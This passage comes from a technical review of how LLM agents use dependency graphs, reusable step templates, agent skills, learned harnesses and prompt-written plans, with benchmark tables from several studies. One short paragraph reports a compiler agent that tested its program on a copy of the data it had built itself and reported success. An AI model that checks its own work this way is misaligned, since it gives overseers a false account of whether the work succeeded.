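Given a request to check tomorrow's weather in Beijing and give travel advice, the system first creates nodes for getting the weather, deciding what the traveller needs and writing the advice. It then splits the decision into one about an umbrella and one about clothing, which can run in parallel because both need only the forecast.

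Zhang and colleagues tested the system with three small models on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The scores are average rewards out of 100. Plan-over-Graph, an earlier graph-based planner, was the strongest competitor:

| Model | Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | ReAct | 7 | 15 | 19 |
| Mistral 7B | Plan-over-Graph | 24 | 24 | 29 |
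| Mistral 7B | Atomic Task Graph | 56 | 63 | 50 |
| Gemma 7B | ReAct | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Gemma 7B | Plan-over-Graph | 33 | 13 | 14 |
| Gemma 7B | Atomic Task Graph | 59 | 65 | 52 |
| Llama 3 8B | ReAct | 3 | 19 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Plan-over-Graph | 21 | 32 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B | Atomic Task Graph | 64 | 68 | 57 |
| GPT-4 | ReAct | 41 | 64 | 66 |

With the graph, Llama 3 8B beat GPT-4 in a plain loop on two of the three benchmarks. The share of ALFWorld runs with an invalid action fell from 43% with ReAct to 12% with the graph.

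It is less clear how much of this improvement came from the dependencies. With Mistral on ALFWorld, the full system scored 49 points higher than ReAct, but removing local repair lowered its score by only 8 points, and removing the simulation lowered it by only 5. Much of the remaining gain may come from splitting the task and giving the model a short prompt for each part, which a plain hierarchy also does.

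Zhang and colleagues also report that the average number of steps on ALFWorld fell from 31 to 18, but they count parallel branches as one step, so the number of actions may not have fallen as much. They acknowledge that the system depends on the model's ability to break down tasks, adds overhead to simple tasks, and may have difficulty locating a failure when observations are noisy.

### A graph compared with a flat set of skills

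GraSP provides a better test of the graph itself. Xia and colleagues gave agents a library of reusable skills, each with declared inputs, requirements and effects. One agent could call the skills in any order. GraSP instead had a model propose a set of skill calls, then used the declared requirements and effects to connect them into a DAG. It checked each step before and after running it. When a step failed, GraSP tried a small repair, such as correcting an argument or inserting a missing prerequisite.

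They tested both designs with DeepSeek V3.2 and removed parts of GraSP to see which ones mattered. These are the results on the familiar tasks of two benchmarks:

| Design | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Flat set of skills | 74.9 | 79.6 |
| GraSP without the graph, steps in sequence | 76.8 | 81.5 |
| GraSP, replanning the whole task after a failure | 77.4 | 81.8 |
| GraSP without local repair | 78.6 | 82.9 |
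| Full GraSP | 80.6 | 84.9 |

The graph and the features that need it added about 3.5 points, much less than the gains in Zhang and colleagues' study. Adding a memory of past successes to the flat design raised scores by about 1.5 points, so the difference between the top and bottom rows overstates the graph's effect. Replanning the whole task did slightly worse than leaving failures unrepaired. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the agent repeating finished work, but the gap is about one point, similar to the variation between runs.

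GraSP's advantage over the flat design was statistically significant on five of six test sets. The exception was InterCode, where the agent turns a request into a shell command and the difference was 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −0.9 to 1.9). InterCode tasks are short and contain few dependencies, so a graph offers little benefit.

Xia and colleagues also argue that the work needed for a repair does not grow with the length of the plan. If each step feeds about *d* others and a repair reaches *h* arrows from the failure, the repair changes around *dʰ* steps, which they put at four or five in ALFWorld. This is true only because GraSP limits how far a repair can reach. In the refund graph, a wrong order lookup affects six of the other seven steps, and no local patch could fix them all.

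The clearest evidence that dependencies matter comes from 387 live cases in Tencent's agent service. With the flat set of skills, the agent ran dependent steps in the wrong order in 8.7% of cases, compared with 1.8% for GraSP. Failures from unchecked intermediate results fell from 7.0% to 2.2%. The rate of wrong skill choices, which a dependency graph isn't expected to reduce, stayed nearly the same (3.9% and 3.4%). The overall failure rate halved, from 26.1% to 13.1%.

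### Goal-Oriented Graphs in Minecraft

A graph can also supply knowledge the model lacks. Leung, Wang and Shen (2025), in *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs*, built one for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. A diamond axe requires diamonds, which require an iron pickaxe, which requires smelted iron, and so on back to chopping down a tree.

Leung and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read 514 pages of the Minecraft wiki and 859 recipe files in small chunks. The model extracted goals from each chunk, such as "craft planks", together with the tools and materials they require and what they produce. A program merged the results by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If two goals had similar names, requirements and products, the program kept one. If only the names differed, it stored the new name as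 an alias. The program connected goals by matching the requirements of one to the products of another. Arrows in this graph run from a goal to its prerequisites, the opposite of the refund graph.

When the agent receives a task, the program retrieves the three goals with the most similar names, and a model picks the right one. The program follows the arrows to collect all the prerequisites and computes a list of the tools and materials the agent will need. A model writes a plan from the goals and the list. STEVE-1, a separate model that turns short instructions into keyboard and mouse input, then plays the game. If a step fails because an item is missing, the planner uses the graph again to add steps for obtaining it.

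The experiment covered 66 tasks, with 30 runs of each task for every combination of method and model. Leung and colleagues compared their graph with three alternatives: no graph, a graph made from the recipe files alone, and GraphRAG, a method for retrieving knowledge from documents. GraphRAG links things instead of goals, with entries such as "logs, crafted into, wooden planks". The table shows success rates in percent, first for Llama 3.2 Vision (90 billion parameters) and then for Gemma 3 (27 billion):

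| Tasks | No graph | GraphRAG | Recipe graph | Goal-Oriented Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 84 / 89 | 80 / 91 | 94 / 96 | 96 / 93 |
| Stone | 57 / 47 | 38 / 48 | 47 / 71 | 80 / 70 |
| Iron | 20 / 16 | 19 / 12 | 54 / 57 | 74 / 66 |
| Gold | 8 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 5 | 72 / 72 |
| Diamond | 0 / 12 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 66 / 32 |
| Redstone (mixed difficulty) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 12 / 13 | 49 / 48 |
| Armor (mixed difficulty) | 24 / 24 | 27 / 6 | 32 / 35 | 54 / 56 |

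The graph made little difference on wood tasks, but it raised the success rate on gold tasks, which need long chains of prerequisites, from almost zero to 72%.

GraphRAG used the same documents and extraction model as the Goal-Oriented Graph, but its graph had 12,388 nodes, compared with the Goal-Oriented Graph's 703. GraphRAG often did no better than using no graph, and it did much worse on stone tasks with Llama. Leung and colleagues explain that a node like "stone" connects to many different tools, so a request for a stone axe brings a lot of irrelevant text into the prompt. The recipe graph was built from less information. For instance, recipes don't show which pickaxe can mine which ore, so part of the Goal-Oriented Graph's lead over the recipe graph comes from the extra information in the wiki.

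A further test of the written plans suggests that the models were helped mainly by the list of materials, for which a program had followed the graph's arrows and added up the quantities. When the planner received only the list, 95–97% of its plans could reach the goal, depending on the model. Without the list, 14–37% could, whether or not the planner received the graph. Adding the graph to the list raised Llama's score to 100% but lowered Gemma's from 95% to 83%.

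To test the effect of noise, Leung and colleagues had a model rewrite the recipes as ordinary prose and built a new graph from that prose. The share of plans that could reach the goal fell from 100% to 97% for Llama, from 98% to 95% for Qwen 2.5-VL and from 83% to 66% for Gemma. The new graph sometimes omitted the fuel needed for smelting or overstated how much a mining action produces. The test scored the plans without running them in the game. It also kept the recipes correct, so it doesn't show what would happen if the source documents were wrong or contradicted each other.

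Minecraft is a good test of whether correct prerequisites help a model complete long chains of steps, because its recipes are fixed and thoroughly documented, and the game shows exactly which item is missing. A shop's refund procedure, by contrast, may depend on unwritten exceptions, and nobody may notice a wrong step until a customer complains. The Minecraft results therefore don't show how well a model could extract a graph from a company's documents. Leung and colleagues limit their claims to fields where people can express the knowledge as goals, preconditions and effects.

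### Loops

Some Minecraft recipes are reversible. Players can combine iron ingots into a block and turn the block back into ingots, which creates a cycle in the graph. Leung and colleagues drop such cycles, which is harmless because an agent that starts with nothing can't use them to get iron.

Other work requires repetition. A programmer tests the code, fixes what failed and tests it again. If "test" and "fix" each depend on the other, neither can start. A DAG can include a fixed number of rounds as separate steps, or put the loop inside one step with a retry limit. Graph Harness permits retries of a step, but it needs a new version of the plan when a failure requires different steps.

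Another solution is to let an arrow lead back to an earlier step. The arrow then means "go here next" instead of "this must finish first". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that every such loop needs a stopping rule, such as a counter that sends the task to a person after three failed attempts.

*Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Gharzeddine and Saab, 2026) tested graphs in which an agent can move from any subtask to any other. After each subtask, a model reads written rules such as "if verification fails, return to Execute" and picks the next subtask. The paper compared this design with ReAct and with a DAG that let the agent retry the current subtask but not return to an earlier one. Free movement helped on ALFWorld, where an agent may need to resume its search after looking in the wrong place. On TextCraft, a crafting game in which prerequisites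 are mostly known, it often added overhead without improving results. On open-ended financial questions, success was low with every design because the agents had trouble finding and combining evidence. Complete graphs also scale poorly, since *n* subtasks need about *n*² rules, although the graphs in this study had only about three to nine subtasks.

*Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents* keeps the graph but adds a cell for each region that a ring of arrows encloses. To find the cells, its system, TopoPlanner, ignores the direction of the arrows and selects enough of them to connect all the steps without forming a ring. Each remaining arrow then closes one ring, so a connected graph with *V* steps and *E* arrows has *E* − *V* + 1 cells. The refund graph has eight steps and nine arrows, so it has two cells. One could be the region where the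 work splits after the order lookup and rejoins at the approval. Nothing repeats there, so a cell can represent merging branches as well as a loop.

TopoPlanner selects the cells relevant to a request, compresses them into a single vector and gives the vector to a language model, which writes a sequence of tools. With Vicuna-7B, TopoPlanner's accuracy on requests about multimedia files was 55%, compared with 7% for the strongest competitor, which encodes the tool graph without cells. Removing the cells lowered scores for both 7B models tested. But the researchers themselves generated the test cases that contain loops and merges, and they scored the plans without running them. A cell also doesn't specify when a loop should stop. TopoPlanner leaves this to the program that runs the plan, so the agent still needs a counter or a similar rule.

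### Uncertain prerequisites

A DAG either includes a dependency or omits it, but a planner may be unsure whether the dependency exists. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a probability for each dependency that a language model suggests and uses a confidence interval to discard weak ones. With more samples, the same proportion counts as stronger evidence. The lower end of the 95% interval is 38% for a dependency that appears in four out of five samples and 67% for one that appears in 40 out of 50. The method then orders the remaining steps as usual, so the agent gets no information about how uncertain each dependency was. In another Minecraft study, *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025), the agent instead corrects a model's flawed graph as it plays.

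Even when a dependency is certain, the result passed along it may be wrong. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) addresses this by carrying uncertainty from earlier steps forward to the steps that depend on them. For example, if the order lookup returned two possible orders, the payment would remain risky even if the model was confident about every step in between.

Neither method helps much when the steps are unknown at the start. If an engineer asks an agent to find out why a website is down and repair it, the repair depends on the diagnosis. Wei concludes that a fixed DAG is unsuitable for such work and recommends an agent loop or a graph that can change during the run. In programming, some of the new steps can be calculated. CodePlan, a system described in the survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), traces which other parts of a program an edit affects and adds the necessary changes to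 the plan.

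## Reusable templates for carrying out a step

A dependency graph can place the eligibility check after the order lookup, but it doesn't specify how to do the check. With the same graph, one run could take the delivery date from the order record and another could take it from the customer's message. A step template fixes such details so that the step works the same way every time. The shop might write this one:

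| Part | Eligibility check, version 3 |
|---|---|
| When to use it | The customer wants a refund for a delivered item that the shop itself sold |
| Inputs | Order record; date of the customer's request |
| Permitted tools | Read-only access to the order database |
| Instructions | Count the days from delivery to the request. The customer is eligible if the count is 30 or less. If the record has no delivery date, answer "cannot decide". |
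| Output | Decision ("eligible", "not eligible" or "cannot decide"); delivery date; number of days |
| Completion test | The delivery date matches the database, the count is correct, and the decision follows from it |
| If the test fails | Try once more, then pass the case to an employee |

For the coffee machine, the output would be "eligible", the delivery date and 12 days. The template uses the date of the request instead of today's date, so a customer who asks on day 29 doesn't lose the refund because the request sat in a queue. The "cannot decide" option gives the model an alternative to guessing. The completion test checks more than the format, because an answer of "eligible" after 45 days would be correctly formatted but wrong.

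STAGE attaches similar contracts to its steps, and ProcLLM uses a separate model call as its completion test. Here ordinary code can run the test by recalculating the answer. But then code could also do the whole check, and the shop wouldn't need a model for it. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, sort steps by the results they can produce, which determines what can run them and what software can check:

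| Kind of step | Possible results | What runs it | What software can check | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXECUTE | Whatever the operation returns | Ordinary code | The effect on the system | Count the days since delivery |
| DECIDE | A label from a declared list, a score or a probability | A model that answers one narrow question | Whether the answer is an allowed one | Does the customer's message report damage? |
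| GENERATE | Anything in the required format | A generative model | The format only | Write to the customer |

A program can reject a DECIDE answer that isn't on the list, but it can't detect a wrong choice from the list. If the shop gave customers with damaged goods 90 days, a model that misread the message could choose the wrong answer from the list, and the program would accept it.

Templates come in three main forms, which leave different amounts to the model:

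| Form | What is fixed | What the model decides | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions (agent skills) | The text and any scripts that come with it | Whether to open the instructions, how to apply them, and each action | The agent doesn't open them, or follows them where they don't apply |
| Workflows from past runs | An example sequence with blanks for the details | Each action | The example came from a faulty run, or the agent follows it too closely |
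| Code with model calls inside it | The order of steps, the tools and the points where a model is called | The answers at those points | The case differs from those the code was built for |

### Agent skills

An agent skill is a folder of instructions for one type of task. Its main file, SKILL.md, contains a name, a one-line description and the procedure. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. The agent starts with only the descriptions and opens a full file when it seems relevant, so a large library takes up little of the prompt.

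*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, with a script marking each result as a pass or a fail. It ran 18 combinations of model and harness on each task, three times with skills and three times without. People had selected the skills, and the task instructions never mentioned them. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

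In one task, agents had to identify flood risks from streamflow data. Without a skill, they improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The pass rate rose to 68.5% when they had a skill that specified the probability distribution US government hydrologists use and the functions for fitting it.

The average gain is probably larger than an ordinary skill would give, because reviewers rejected tasks that skills didn't make easier, and Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter by quality. They also didn't test a control with an equal amount of other text, so part of the gain may come from facts in the skills rather than the step-by-step procedure. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, compared with 10 for tasks with four or more. The longest skills added almost nothing, but only five tasks had them.

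On three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills before a fresh session attempted the task. These are the pass rates in percent:

| Agent | No skills | Skills it wrote | Skills curated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

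Bad content explains only part of this, because the agent never opened the skills in 10 of the 12 runs Li and colleagues examined. Some skills did contain mistakes. For a task on measuring vital signs by radar, the generated skill left out a cross-check that the curated one included, and its plausibility limits were too loose to catch the implausible result it produced.

The size of the loss also depends on the version of the benchmark. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a drop of only 1.3 points on an earlier version. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that the set of tasks has changed, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agent writes these skills after seeing the task and uses them at once, whereas a company would want a library that works on future tasks.

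Models can write good skills if they can revise them. *Skill∞* (2026) optimised skills automatically and reached 60.7% on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% for human-curated skills, 42.9% for ordinary self-written skills and 45.5% for no skills. The optimised skills were specific to each task, so the result is weaker evidence about general-purpose libraries.

An agent given detailed instructions may still fail to follow them. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on standard operating procedures, the documents companies write to tell staff how to do recurring work. Its 1,811 tasks come from ten industries and include patient intake and the classification of dangerous goods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the procedures, data and tools, and human experts checked them. Nandi and colleagues then added irrelevant detail to some procedures and redundant tools to others, to imitate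 real documents.

A ReAct agent completed 48% of the tasks on average, and an agent built on function calls completed 27%. When the agents had many more tools than the task required, they called a wrong one almost every time. This is a reason to list the permitted tools in each template, although the result doesn't show how many failures a shorter list would prevent. The scores come from 2025 models and are probably out of date. (*SOPBench* (2025) is a different benchmark with almost the same name.)

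SOP-Bench also illustrates why a template should list the allowed values. When Claude wrote a patient procedure without a data schema, it included an instruction to calculate a smoking risk index "using preferred methodology". With the schema, it listed the possible values as never, former and current.

### Workflows from past runs

An agent can also derive templates from its own work. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 do this on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites. After each task, a model judges whether the run succeeded. If it did, a model extracts the routines likely to recur and replaces details such as "dry cat food" with a blank for any product name. Each step of the resulting workflow describes the state of the page, the reasoning and the action. The program adds the workflow to the prompt for later tasks.

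This agent completed 35.5% of the tasks. The best earlier agent without human-written workflows completed 23.5%, or 15.0% when given the pages in the same form as the new agent. An agent with 14 workflows written by experts reached 33.0%. Many WebArena tasks are variants of each other, so Wang and colleagues also tested a subset without these variants. The agent still did better there, with 33.2% against 20.5%.

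The gains may not carry over to current models, which are much stronger than GPT-4, but the weaknesses are still relevant. The method doesn't check runs against correct answers, so if the judge mistakes a failed run for a success, a faulty workflow enters the prompt. Agents also had trouble recognising when to depart from a workflow. Wang and colleagues tried turning workflows into functions that carry out a whole sequence of actions at once, but a fixed sequence for booking a flight fails when the site responds to "New York" with a list of nearby airports. On a second benchmark, agents used these functions in only 18.5% of tasks.

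Later systems try to correct and extend what they store. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) reports that Memp can revise its procedures as evidence accumulates. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that also learns from failures and recoveries. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, its memory raised success on single tasks from 69.6% to 73.2%. Success on scenarios, which require the agent to complete every variant of a task, rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. The larger gain on scenarios suggests that the memory mainly made the agent more consistent.

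### Code with model calls inside it

García-Carrasco and colleagues go further and turn records of successful runs into a program. A compiler agent reads the records, writes a graph of EXECUTE, DECIDE and GENERATE steps, and tests it in the same environment. They tried this on three kinds of AppWorld request, such as moving a wake-up alarm and turning off the others. The programs succeeded on all 30 new cases, and the original agent succeeded on 29. The programs' median run cost 98 times less than the agent's and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. The savings covered the cost of building a program after 31 to 50 runs.

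The new cases involved different users and data, but every request had the same wording as one in the recorded runs, so the experiment doesn't show how the programs would handle an unfamiliar request. When compiled from only one record, the alarm program solved four of ten cases and the program for removing songs solved two, because the compiler had treated details of the recorded run as part of the procedure. With three records, both solved all ten. A refund program compiled only from the coffee machine case might send every refund to the manager, even one for 20 dollars.

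An early experiment with the compiler also showed how a completion test can go wrong. The compiler built its own copy of the music data, ran the program on the copy and reported that the program worked. García-Carrasco and colleagues then added a rule that operations must use the real system.

A program can also grow out of failures. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grow the Harness, Not the Context*, start with a harness that can call a model and tools but contains no strategy. Their method, Growing Harness, works like this:

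1. The harness attempts training tasks until it has collected a small group of failures, with a record of which functions ran in each.
2. A stronger model edits those functions, and may add new ones, to fix the failures together. Its instructions are to write code for routine work such as checking formats and deciding when to stop, and to keep model calls for interpreting text.
3. The new harness attempts the failed tasks again.
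4. At intervals, it also runs on a separate gate set. If it succeeds less often there than the last accepted version, the program undoes all the edits since that version.

For each of two benchmarks, the researchers used 200 tasks for training, 50 for the gate and 50 for the final test. BrowseComp-Plus requires searching a fixed collection of documents, and WebArena-Verified is a corrected version of WebArena. The baseline is an ordinary agent loop:

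| Benchmark | Model | Success, loop | Success, learned harness | Model calls per task, loop | Model calls per task, learned harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-oss, 120B | 40.0% | 49.3% | 32.7 | 6.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-oss, 20B | 40.0% | 39.3% | 24.8 | 6.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3.5, 4B | 12.0% | 29.3% | 29.6 | 5.5 |
| WebArena-Verified | GPT-oss, 120B | 30.0% | 45.3% | 26.3 | 3.8 |
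| WebArena-Verified | GPT-oss, 20B | 12.7% | 44.7% | 22.3 | 1.8 |
| WebArena-Verified | Qwen3.5, 4B | 6.7% | 45.3% | 37.8 | 5.4 |

With 50 test tasks, the margins of error are as large as 13 points, so the gain for the largest model on BrowseComp-Plus could be chance. The gains for the two smaller models on WebArena-Verified are too large to be chance. All three models did about equally well on WebArena-Verified with the learned harness, which suggests that performance there depended mostly on the harness's code rather than on the model. Some of that code is written specifically for shopping, forum and map tasks, and the test tasks came from the same three websites as the training tasks.

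The learned harness also cut the cost of running the agent by 74–99%, not counting the cost of training. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-terra wrote the edits, so the small models also benefited from the knowledge of much stronger ones.

### When a template misleads

An agent may pick the wrong template or none. *From Registry to Repository* (2026), a study of how people maintain skills, finds that vague descriptions can prevent an agent from using a skill, and that users respond by listing the exact situations where it applies. "Helps with refunds" is a poor description for the shop's template because it could also match a warranty claim.

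A template can also lower performance on a task it seems to fit. In SkillsBench, skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, which is only four of 54 runs and could be chance, but the run records show plausible causes. Some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy method or displaced a better approach the model would have used by itself. Others led the agent to a tool it couldn't debug. SkillsBench proposes that every skill state its limits and offer a simpler fallback.

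García-Carrasco and colleagues describe two earlier systems that enforce such limits in software. TraceCompiler won't build a workflow if the recorded runs don't determine the details of an irreversible action. PreAct replays a recorded procedure on a graphical interface, but returns control to the agent when the screen doesn't match the expected one.

A correct template can become wrong when something around it changes. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) lists four sources of change: the model, the tools' interfaces, the communication protocols and the skills themselves. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) studied 105 software releases that had made existing skills partly obsolete. The typical set of skills contained 92 outdated lines, and nothing alerted the agent to them. Six AI agents then tried to update the skills using the official record of changes. The best agent scored 69.7% on a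 measure that combines the share of outdated lines it changed with the share of its edits that were necessary. GPT-5.4 changed 75% of the outdated lines, but 44% of the lines it changed were not listed as outdated.

Identifying exactly which assumption has failed helps a model repair a skill. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces SkillGuard, which extracts a skill's assumptions about outside software and keeps only those that the procedure depends on. For example, it keeps a version number in an installation command but ignores the same number in a comment. SkillGuard detected 76% of known harmful changes and raised no false alarms in 599 cases without a harmful change. A model that was given the broken assumption repaired 78% of skills in one round, compared with 10% when it was told only that the skill was outdated. Fan and colleagues counted a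 repair as successful if the new value had replaced the old one in the text, which doesn't prove that the procedure works.

A validation gate tests the procedure itself. In a ten-step experiment on BrowseComp-Plus, Growing Harness reached 36% on the final test with its gate and 22% without it. Without the gate, success on the gate tasks rose to 30% and then fell to 16% as later edits broke earlier abilities. Each version was run only once, and a gate with 50 tasks can easily miss damage to a rare case. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that most skill libraries don't retest a stored procedure before using it.

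The shop would also need a gate. Suppose an update to the order database puts the promised delivery date in the field that used to hold the actual one. The eligibility template still runs, and its completion test still passes because the test reads the same field. To catch the error, the shop could keep test orders with known delivery dates and run the template on them whenever the database, the model or the policy changes.

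Version numbers help with deliberate changes. If the shop shortens the refund period to 14 days, customers who bought the coffee machine earlier may still be entitled to 30. The shop can keep version 3 for their orders and use version 4 for new ones. If each case also records the version the agent used, the shop can later find any refunds decided under the wrong rule.

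## Whether agents follow a plan written in their prompt

The simplest way to give an agent any of these structures is to write it in the prompt. Several popular programming agents do this. Their standing instructions tell the model to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix, but nothing in the harness checks that the model follows these steps.

A plan written in the prompt is only advisory, and its influence may fade as file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning fill the model's context. The model also has working habits from its training. nilenso's *Trajectory shapes* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' logs, finds that Claude starts editing early and works the problem out as it goes, while GPT reads first and then tries to fix everything at once. A written plan may therefore fit one model's habits and conflict with another's.

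### Measuring compliance

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents*, analysed 16,991 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for programming tasks. Most of the runs were on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. Four models from 2024 and 2025 attempted the issues with eight versions of the plan. The standard plan has four phases:

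1. Navigation: find and read the relevant files.
2. Reproduction: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the code.
4. Validation: run the reproduction test and write further tests of the fix.

A program labels each action in a run with its phase and then computes three scores. Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan and *S* the set of phases that occur in the run:

- Coverage is |Φ ∩ *S*| / |Φ|, the share of planned phases that occur at least once.
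- Order is *L* / |Φ|, where *L* is the largest number of planned phases whose first occurrences come in the planned order.
- Fidelity is |Φ| / |Φ ∪ *S*|, which falls when the run contains kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention.

Overall compliance is the geometric mean of the three, (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

In one run, the agent started on a reproduction test at step 1, first explored the code at step 5, patched it at step 8 and validated the patch at step 10. It went through all four planned phases and no others, so coverage and fidelity are both 1. Only reproduction, patch and validation follow the planned order, so the order score is 3/4. Overall compliance is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91, but the agent failed to fix the bug. In another failed run, the agent read the code, patched it and submitted the patch. It skipped half the phases, so coverage and order are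 both 0.5 and overall compliance is 0.63.

The measure considers only the first occurrence of each phase, so an agent that tests its fix, edits the code again and submits without retesting can still score 1. It also gives every phase the same weight. If the shop's agent carried out all five refund steps but sent the payment just before getting approval, its order score would be 4/5 and its overall compliance 0.93, even though it broke the most important rule.

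### How models used the standard plan

The four models departed from the plan in different ways, and DeepSeek-R1 complied with it least. Devstral-small, a coding model from Mistral, went through the phases in order but also did a lot of work outside the plan, such as running the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy issues and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, but it often left out phases or changed their order.

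Devstral-small and R1 complied with the plan significantly more in successful runs than in failed ones. V3 showed no clear difference. GPT-5 mini complied slightly more in failed runs, though that may be chance. This could also happen if it follows the plan mainly on hard issues, which it fails more often. Issue difficulty could distort the comparison for the other models too, so experiments that change the plan are better evidence of whether it helps.

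### Changing the plan

This table shows how the success of three of the models changed compared with the standard plan:

| Change to the plan | Devstral-small | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan at all | Small drop | Small drop | Larger drop |
| Reproduction left out | Clear drop | Clear drop | Drop |
| Validation left out | Smaller drop than without reproduction | Large drop | Slight drop |
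| Existing tests added at the start and end | Minimal drop | Minimal drop | Larger drop |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Patch moved before reproduction | Moderate drop | Moderate drop | From 191 to 196 issues solved |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Rise | Rise | Rise |

Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. When Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, the outcome varied on 99 to 213 of the 500 issues, depending on the model. V3's gain of five issues from the reordered plan is well within that variation. On the issues where V3's outcome did not vary across those runs, its success rate was 38.3% with the standard plan and 38% with the reordered one.

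R1 did poorly after almost any edit to the plan. When the plan left out reproduction, R1 wrote tool calls in the wrong format on 349 issues, which often ended the run early. When the only change was a summary added at the end, it made these format errors on 413 issues. Its low scores with the edited plans are therefore weak evidence of whether those plans were good.

Removing the plan entirely lowered success for all four models. Success fell only a little for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, because they mostly follow a similar procedure without being told to. It fell more for V3 and R1, although they had followed the plan less closely. Without the plan, they mostly read the code, patched it and stopped. A plan can evidently help an agent that follows only part of it, perhaps by keeping the agent from stopping too soon.

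Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan does more harm than no plan. The best evidence is that Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that omitted only the reproduction phase. The models seem to have taken the omission to mean that they should skip the step. Similarly, if the shop forgot to list the eligibility rule, a model that would otherwise have checked eligibility might not do so. The conclusion doesn't hold for every model and every omission, though. V3 did only slightly worse when the plan left out the validation phase, and its performance dropped more when it had no plan.

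Adding a sensible step to the plan, such as running the existing tests first, can also make an agent perform worse. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran those tests unprompted. V3 didn't, and when the plan included this step, the long test output led it to set up the test environment instead of finding the bug. Liu and colleagues argue that developers should train models to follow whatever plan they receive, instead of training one workflow into them.

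Another option is to fit the plan to the model's habits. In *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (Hayashi, Pang and colleagues, 2025), an agent attempted an issue, summarised its attempt as a short plan, and then tried again with the plan in its prompt. This raised success on SWE-bench Verified with several models. But the plan also records what the agent learned about the particular bug, so the gain doesn't come only from the better fit.

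### Reminders and unfamiliar tasks

If the plan loses influence because it is buried under later text, repeating it should help. Reminders every five steps raised success for all four models, and Liu and colleagues report that they kept agents from exploring unrelated directories. However, compliance rose only for V3 and stayed about the same for the others, so the reminders may have worked mainly by bringing the model's attention back to the task. Comparing them with reminders that repeat only the issue description would test this, but the study didn't do so. Whatever the explanation, reminders take little effort to add.

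The researchers also used SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark designed to overlap less with models' training data. The models solved so few of its 266 Python issues that the comparison used only the 31 that at least one model had solved with the standard plan. Average compliance across all the plans was 13% lower than on SWE-bench Verified. V3 and R1 often alternated between reading and patching without reaching validation.

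The drop could mean that the models had partly memorised how to work on the more familiar benchmark, or that agents lose track of a plan when a task is hard. The data can't separate these explanations. The 31 issues are also unsuitable for comparing success rates between plans, because the standard plan was already known to suit all of them.

### Plans that agents write for themselves

SWE-agent's developers wrote its plan. Oota and colleagues studied plans that the model writes for each task, using the three conditions described earlier: a plain loop, the same loop with the model's plan in the prompt, and a program that enforces the planning mode the model declared. They tested Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B on ALFWorld, WebArena, SWE-bench Verified and Mind2Web, a set of 1,341 tasks on websites. Each experiment used three random seeds.

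The next table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent carried out its own advisory plan in the declared order. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest of the three models:

| Benchmark | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27 | 53–92 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 28–45 | 62–73 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 | 4–11 |
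| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25 | 33–48 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 | 0–4 |
| WebArena | 42–68 | 66–85 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 | 5–33 |

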